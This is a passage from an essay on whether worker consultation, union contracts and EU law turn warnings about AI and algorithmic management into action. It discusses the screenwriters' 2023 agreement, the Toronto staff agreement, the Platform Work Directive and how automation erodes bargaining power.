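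The comparison with AI is even weaker for slow changes in power. Scientists can compare rats exposed to saccharin with rats that had none, but nobody can run the same society with and without power concentration. By Hansen and Tickner's standard, most structural warnings about AI would stay in the "uncertain" row for decades. A warning can also change the outcome it predicts, as may have happened with OpenAI, whereas calling saccharin dangerous had no effect on whether it caused cancer.

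Their argument about the consequences of error transfers better. They point out that regulators can often correct an unnecessary rule fairly quickly, while a neglected hazard may do lasting harm. If gradual disempowerment is irreversible, that asymmetry is even larger for AI. But the argument depends on the precaution being reversible. A government that took control of all advanced AI because it feared private AI companies might find that power hard to give back, even if its fears had been mistaken.

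A fairer record would need to start with the warnings instead of the outcomes. Researchers could collect everything that Dutch rights groups published about government data systems in 2014, when few people had heard of SyRI, and find out what became of each system. They would need to define a false alarm beforehand and use scorers who didn't know which group had issued each warning. They could then apply the same rules to the Council of State's advice from that year to see whether the campaigners had identified risks any better than the government's own advisers.

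## Does bargaining or consultation turn a warning into action?

The Dutch Council of State warned about SyRI in 2014, and the government went ahead anyway. Workers face the same problem when an employer hears their complaint and changes nothing. Consultation and bargaining have influenced how individual employers use software, but neither gives workers much say over power outside their workplace.

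### An experiment in three German firms

Milanez (2025) describes a laboratory experiment on consultation in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which Milanez varied in ways that affected productivity and job quality. In the consultations, workers, managers and members of the works council, a body that employees elect to represent them within a firm, agreed on a design that they thought would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

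Suppose software saves time by giving each task to whoever is nearest, which leaves one person lifting heavy parts all day. If the manager doesn't know about the lifting, and the worker doesn't know that rotating the heavy work would barely reduce output, both can benefit from talking.

But they could reach agreement without anyone learning of a new problem. The manager may have already known about the lifting and dealt with it only because the works council was present. The experiment's main result is an agreement, which fits either explanation, so it doesn't show that consultation revealed problems managers had missed. Researchers could test this by asking managers to list a system's problems before a consultation and counting how many the workers add.

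The gains are also what participants in a simulation expected, and they might not last on a real production line. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) omit this qualification in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* when they write that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. Milanez is more careful and calls for studies with more participants, industries and countries. Germany is a favourable setting for consultation because managers there need the works council's agreement on some matters, including how they use technology to monitor performance. American warehouse managers usually don't need such agreement, so they lack this reason to listen to workers.

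Works councils seem to notice things managers don't. German works councils tend to fear that AI will give employees less say in decisions and subject their individual performance to closer scrutiny, while managers see hardly any change. If the councils are right, managers could learn something new about a shift in power by consulting them.

But managers already know about many other problems. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Nearly two thirds of those whose firms used algorithmic management had noticed at least one problem with it. 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said the software did not adequately protect workers' health. Managers in the United States, where firms had adopted the most tools, reported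 the most problems. Workers who complained about these problems would often be telling managers what they already knew, and would need some way to make managers act.

### What American union members know about their contracts

A union contract is one way to turn a warning into action, since an employer that breaks it may have to answer to an arbitrator. For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. He asked whether their contracts required the employer to do any of six things: tell workers before introducing electronic monitoring or automated tracking, explain how it would use the data, limit what it collected, let workers see their data, let them correct it, or let them dispute decisions based on it.

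Of the members, 38% reported at least one of these provisions and 42% did not know whether they had any, so even if everyone else answered correctly, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. Advance notice was the most common provision, reported by 23%, and 12% reported a right to correct data.

The survey covered what members believed was in their contracts, but not whether anyone had used those provisions. A right to dispute a decision is of little use to a member who doesn't know she has it. The closest measure of influence was whether members felt they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology, and 38% agreed that they did while 34% disagreed. About a quarter of all members said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but had no such input. If they are right, they can do little about the effects they have noticed.

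Members who reported more provisions also agreed more strongly that they had input. Each extra provision was associated with 0.31 points more agreement on a five-point scale, or 0.21 after adjusting for members' characteristics, industry and union, according to the appendix that the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, published with the survey. Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that the provisions cause the feeling, since a member who goes to union meetings will probably know more of her contract and also feel that people listen to her.

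Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to report a provision, as were those whose unions had invited members to bargaining sessions. The link with strike preparation fits the idea that employers concede more to unions with more power. The link with inviting members might mean that ordinary members raise risks their negotiators would miss, or only that people who attend remember what was agreed.

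It is less clear that contracts keep up with the technology. Of union members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported a provision, compared with 23% for contracts from 2022 and 36% for those from 2024 or 2025. Workers in retail and manufacturing report above-average monitoring, but union members in those industries were among the least likely to report provisions about monitoring, so the lack of a provision is poor evidence that workers have nothing to worry about.

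### Clauses as a record of warnings

Contracts are still useful evidence of what workers foresaw, because they have dates and describe risks in some detail. A well-known example is the agreement that ended the Hollywood screenwriters' strike in 2023. The Writers Guild of America had asked for rules limiting AI that spring, but the studios had offered only consultation, through annual meetings about technology. The studios accepted rules after a strike of 148 days.

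The writers feared that a studio could have software produce a bad first draft and then hire a writer to "rewrite" it, since studios generally pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one. The writer would still have a job, so employment statistics would not show the change. Under the 2023 agreement, a machine draft does not reduce the writer's pay or credit. Translators face much the same problem when agencies pay them a lower rate to correct machine output.

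The guild made its demands early, within about five months of ChatGPT's release and before economists published their first figures on work freelancers had lost to it. But the writers were predicting a practice rather than reporting one, and the rule makes it hard to know whether studios would have adopted it.

*The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) describes a more recent case at the University of Toronto, where more than 6,100 administrative and technical staff prepared to strike that autumn after three months of negotiations. The university had announced that it would save 20 million dollars by not replacing people who left. Talks centred on job security, but AI became more important over the summer. The two sides settled at the last minute, agreeing to stronger job protection and a "letter of intent" on AI.

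| Clause | Agreement | Risk it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts don't reduce writers' pay or credit | Screenwriters, 2023 | Studios relabel writing as cheaper rewriting |
| Studios disclose any AI material they give a writer | Screenwriters, 2023 | Writers don't know what they are working from |
| Studios can't force writers to use AI | Screenwriters, 2023 | Writers lose control over how they work |
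| Employees' data needs protection | Toronto, 2026 | Surveillance |
| People use their own judgement to review employment decisions | Toronto, 2026 | Software decides whom to promote or dismiss |
| AI's effect on administrative work needs monitoring | Toronto, 2026 | Jobs disappear before anybody measures the loss |

The Toronto letter is much weaker than the screenwriters' rules. It recognises a need for these things but, as Wexler notes, gives staff no outright protection from chatbots and AI agents. Canadian employers have resisted firmer commitments, arguing that the technology is moving too fast and nobody knows its effects. The monitoring clause suits both sides because it commits the university to little but could give the union the records it would need to argue for firmer commitments.

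A final contract includes only the terms the employer would accept. The screenwriters and the studios could not agree on whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, so the guild only reserved the right to argue that this was forbidden. Someone reading the contract's main rules could underestimate how much writers worried about training. Unions' opening demands would be a better record of workers' concerns. Researchers could collect several years of these demands, note when each risk first appears, and compare those dates with the first published research on the same risk. They could also estimate a false-alarm rate, which the campaigners' record lacks, by counting the demands about dangers that never materialised.

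Every risk in the table concerns a particular job or workplace. None is a warning that a few companies might come to dominate the economy, or that people might permanently lose influence. The staff in Toronto may have thought of these risks. However, their contract is with a university, which can decide whether to replace an administrator who leaves but not who owns the leading AI models.

### What European law requires

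Some laws require employers to inform and consult workers, even workers who could never organise a strike. Some defenders of participation argue that it needs legal force to work. If they are right, these laws should make warnings more effective. The most important new law is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

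The directive gives platform workers the right to information about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions, and to contest decisions about their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It also makes it easier for them to establish that they are employees. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated monitoring or decision-making system. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay for one if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms also may not use personal data to predict whether people will exercise rights such as collective bargaining. This ban would be relevant if a platform built a system like Amazon's Atlas that focused on individuals.

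An EU directive generally takes effect through national laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. All but four countries missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, and Lithuania seems to have been the fourth (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli found that about half of the remaining countries were debating bills. Unions warned that some governments planned to weaken existing labour laws.

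Germany was among the late countries. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called on the federal government to present a bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that a ban on subcontracting would help. If a courier works for a subcontractor but takes instructions from the platform's app, the company she can bargain with may not control the app.

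Even in the four countries that met the deadline, workers will find it difficult to use a right to contest decisions if nobody tells them when a decision has been made. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) discusses freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Taskrabbit whose invitations from clients gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings influence who gets work, but a freelancer who falls from third place to thirtieth may notice only that fewer clients write to her.

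The directive doesn't cover most employees, because they don't work through platforms. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that employers can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts, and that the AI Act doesn't apply to management software that isn't AI. The European Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act, including a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for the act in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to approve it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments before an employer introduces a system, and to make employers suspend systems that prove harmful.

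There is some evidence that such laws matter. In the OECD's survey, 90% of American firms and 79% of European ones used some form of algorithmic management. But 67% of the American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% of the European ones, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*. If European firms were just slower to adopt technology, we would expect the two gaps to be similar in size. Stan attributes the gap in sanctions to the law. The OECD is more cautious about why firms avoid the most intrusive tools. It mentions regulation, but also the attitudes of employers and workers, and negotiation between them.

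### Who can't bargain, and who may not want to

About one in ten American workers belongs to a union. If 38% of union members know they have a provision on monitoring, they make up roughly 4% of the workforce, but 69% of workers in an earlier survey by Hertel-Fernandez reported some kind of electronic monitoring. The economist Sandrine Cazes notes that union membership and collective agreement coverage have declined in many OECD countries. Freelancers are in a particularly weak position in the United States, where translators could be breaking competition law if they agreed on a minimum rate.

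Contracts also mainly protect people who already have jobs. An employer that promises its union not to dismiss anyone can still stop hiring, and the best evidence so far suggests that AI has affected young people's employment mostly through reduced hiring. The graduates who would have filled the posts at Toronto had no vote on the agreement. Staff there did fight the university's decision to leave posts empty, perhaps because they have to do the extra work.

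Some unions also have good reasons to welcome AI. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how data centres have kept construction workers employed while most other commercial building has shrunk. Companies spent a record $6.5 billion building data centres in July 2026. One electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices, and unions in the building trades have fought state and national proposals to pause construction. A coalition of 14 of these unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers, and its president does not support a national pause on data centres.

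Other unions object to the data centres. In September, the president of an office workers' union argued in *The Guardian* that labour should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. The electricians may understand that AI threatens office jobs and still prefer steady work for their own members. But a federation has to keep both groups, and Mills Rodrigo thinks this division explains why American labour leaders have been reluctant to join the roughly seven in ten Americans who oppose AI data centres in their area. Disagreement within the labour movement can therefore stop a warning before it reaches employers or government.

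This is also a reason to be careful about treating union statements as the view of affected groups. A government that consulted only the building trades would hear that AI creates good jobs, while one that consulted only office workers would hear the opposite, and both accounts could be accurate.

### When warnings come too late or carry too little weight

Consultation often starts after the important decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence over it. By then the employer has usually signed a contract with the supplier and may have planned its budget around the savings. Practitioners in the study by Kallina and colleagues made a similar complaint about stakeholder involvement in general. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from the Brussels office of Finland's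 unions, calls for workers to have a say before new technology reaches the workplace. Some German works councils have already negotiated this. At one telecommunications company, agreements require management to consult the council before buying AI tools and to set out its plans for the next two years.

Even two years' notice of one company's plans would not show workers where the whole economy was heading, and no one has to consult them about the combined effect of many companies' plans. If a thousand employers each consult their staff about a modest change, every consultation may go well, and workers in general may still end up with much less bargaining power.

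The most serious difficulty is that automation reduces workers' power to resist further automation. Suppose a strike costs an insurance company £1 million a day, and its staff can strike for 20 days. The company should be willing to accept any demand that costs it less than £20 million, such as a limit on automation that would cost it £10 million. If software later keeps 70% of the business running during a strike, the same 20 days cost only £6 million, and the company can refuse. It can then automate more work, which weakens the next strike further.

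Employers may also use software to make organising harder. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power?* calls this "algorithmic unionbusting", and Amazon's monitoring of union activity is the best-documented example. Steffens, a former officer of the Communications Workers of America, testified to Congress that union leaders and worker advocates she speaks to share the fear that AI will weaken workers' ability to organise.

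The insurance example assumes that every worker is equally easy to replace. Those who remain after automation may be harder to replace than those who left, as when a few engineers keep a whole system running, and they could win a lot by striking. The building trades have this leverage now, because AI companies urgently need data centres and can't yet build them without electricians. The trades could in principle make their labour conditional on protections for office workers, but so far they have mostly used their influence to keep construction going.

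### Proposals to strengthen bargaining

Many people in the labour movement conclude that workers need stronger rights while they still have the power to win them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that unions enable them to win protection. It cites existing contracts as evidence that unions can do this. The Center for American Progress also points to contracts that prevent job losses, limit surveillance or give workers a share of productivity gains. These contracts show that some unions can turn a concern into a rule, but they don't show that workers are better than others at identifying risks.

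The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would fine employers for breaking labour law and let more independent contractors join unions. It would also provide for arbitration when a new union and an employer can't agree on a first contract. Similar powers helped Amazon's workers in British Columbia get a first contract. The bill would also stop employers from permanently replacing strikers with other workers, though that protection matters less if software can do the strikers' jobs.

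Arbitration and works councils' rights don't depend entirely on the threat of a strike. A German works council can withhold its agreement to monitoring software even if the firm could manage without half its staff. Industry-wide bargaining can protect people whose workplace has no union. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), a working paper from the International Labour Organization, covers examples of negotiation at every level from a single workplace to a whole country. Unions are most likely to raise power concentration in national negotiations, because governments, unlike ordinary employers, can regulate AI companies.

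But workers need political influence to get these laws and keep them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will have less reason to listen to workers as they rely less on workers' labour and taxes. Legal rights would then delay the loss of bargaining power but might not prevent it. The delay could still be valuable, because keeping an established right is much easier than winning a new one once strikes are no longer a threat. A union that expects to grow weaker should therefore ask for long contracts and permanent consultation rights now, even if that means a smaller pay rise.
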